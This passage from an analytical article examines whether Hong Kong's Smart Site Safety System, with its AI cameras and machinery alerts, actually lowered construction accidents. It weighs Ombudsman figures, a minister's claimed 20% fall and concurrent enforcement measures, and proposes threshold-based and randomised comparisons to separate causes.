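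The table is consistent with either a large benefit or none, depending on how long sites operated with and without full 4S. If the average site had 30 months without it and then six months with it, about 15 sites would have had an injury in those six months even if 4S made no difference, almost the same as the actual 14. If the two periods were 18 months each, the expected number would be about 43, and 14 would be an impressive result.

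Six sites had a fatal accident, none of them after full adoption. This is also weak evidence, because if six fatal accidents happened at random times over the 36 months in the first example, there would be a 33% chance that none happened in the last six months.

Public works sites had six fatal accidents in 2023, and the Ombudsman noted that the number had not dropped. Those accidents must have happened under smaller or older contracts, or on sites where 4S was absent or incomplete.

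In one of the report's case studies, a worker on a public works site died after gripping a damaged live cable on a wet floor. The site's safety officer had already found damaged cables and cables lying on wet ground, and the safety committee had recorded such problems in its minutes. Better detection by cameras would not have solved this problem, because managers already knew about it.

The Ombudsman recommended wider use of 4S on private sites and a thorough study of the accidents on fully equipped ones. The Development Bureau had suggested that unsafe acts by workers may explain some of these accidents, but the AI cameras are supposed to catch such acts. The central platform should hold the alerts and video from each of the 14 sites. Investigators could use them to find out whether the system missed the danger, warned too late, or gave a warning that nobody acted on.

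### Did 4S cause the 20% fall in accidents?

In August 2026, the Secretary for Development, Bernadette Linn, announced that construction accident rates had fallen by roughly 20% between 2023 and 2025. RTHK reports that Linn attributed this largely to 4S, which about 80% of sites now have. The official account of the speech gives both figures but does not state that 4S caused the fall.

Linn's 80% figure probably leaves out most small jobs. In 2024 the government expected 500 labelled sites to make up more than 60% of all construction sites, so its total was at most about 830. Yet the Labour Department counted 35,971 unfinished construction works at the end of that year. If Linn's figure is a share of the smaller total, about 660 sites have 4S, or less than 2% of the works the Labour Department counted. These sites are much larger than average, so their share of workers is far higher. But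 the Labour Department has found that many fatal accidents happen on short jobs or ones with few workers, which 4S mostly doesn't cover.

4S would also have to be very effective to explain the whole fall. If the sites that have it carry out 80% of all construction work, and none of them had it in 2023, it must have prevented 25% of their accidents. If 4S instead already covered 30% of the work in 2023, the figure rises to 36%. Those accidents include cuts and strained backs, which few 4S devices could prevent.

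Meanwhile, the government also raised the penalties for safety offences, revised codes of practice, ran special enforcement operations and updated compulsory training. The Development Bureau suspended 22 contractors from bidding for public works in 2023, up from nine in 2022, and ordered 49 safety audits, up from 12. In November 2023 it began giving bidders merit or demerit points for their safety record. Any of these measures could have lowered the accident rate, and a contractor afraid of suspension might both maintain its 4S equipment better and supervise its workers more closely.

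Fatal accidents have not followed the same trend. By 24 August 2026 there had been 15 that year, as many as in the whole of 2025. The 2025 total probably excludes the major fire at a Tai Po housing estate, which *CIC Master Talk in Safety Leadership Culture* (Ho, 2026) leaves out of a list of that year's fatal accidents. At this pace 2026 would end with about 23, compared with an earlier average of 20 a year. With such small numbers, a rise like this would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

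Ho, who chairs the Construction Industry Council, blamed a culture of rushing for all 15 accidents. In the South China Morning Post article *Tighter site safety urged after Hong Kong records over 60 industrial accidents*, Lin (2026) reported union concern about back-to-back deaths involving heavy machinery, the danger that the compulsory alert systems address. It would be useful to know whether those sites had working systems.

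### A comparison that could separate the causes

As with ConstructAI, a before-and-after figure cannot show what caused the change. A better study would compare accidents per hour worked over the same months at sites with and without 4S that faced the same penalties, codes and training.

The HK$30 million threshold helps show whether the Smart Site Safety System (4S) reduced accidents. Public works contracts worth HK$25 million to HK$30 million are probably much like those worth HK$30 million to HK$35 million, but only the larger ones had to adopt 4S. If accident rates fell equally in both groups, something other than 4S was probably responsible.

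Researchers could also compare types of accident on the same sites. Crane and machinery alerts should reduce the number of people hit by loads or vehicles but have no effect on electrocutions. The Development Bureau told the Ombudsman that accidents had fallen in some high-risk operations that use 4S, such as lifting and work in confined spaces, but the report gives no figures for them.

Comparing labelled sites with unlabelled ones would be less useful. Contractors who apply for a label may already be more careful, and sites without one will face stricter inspections, according to the Development Bureau's *Wider Adoption of Smart Site Safety System to Uplift Site Safety*.

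No published comparison appears to separate the effect of 4S from that of the other changes. One obstacle is the small number of sites. About a third of the sites in the Ombudsman's table had at least one injury. At that rate, a study that compared only the share of sites with an injury would need about 750 sites in each group to reliably detect a 20% reduction, but Hong Kong awarded only 285 large public works contracts in five years. Counting every accident and every hour worked, and including private projects, would make better use of the data.

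Extending 4S to all public works would end the comparison between contracts above and below the threshold, because the smaller ones would no longer be exempt. The government could keep a comparison group by introducing 4S on the smaller contracts in random order over a year or two, and recording accidents and working hours on all of them from the start.
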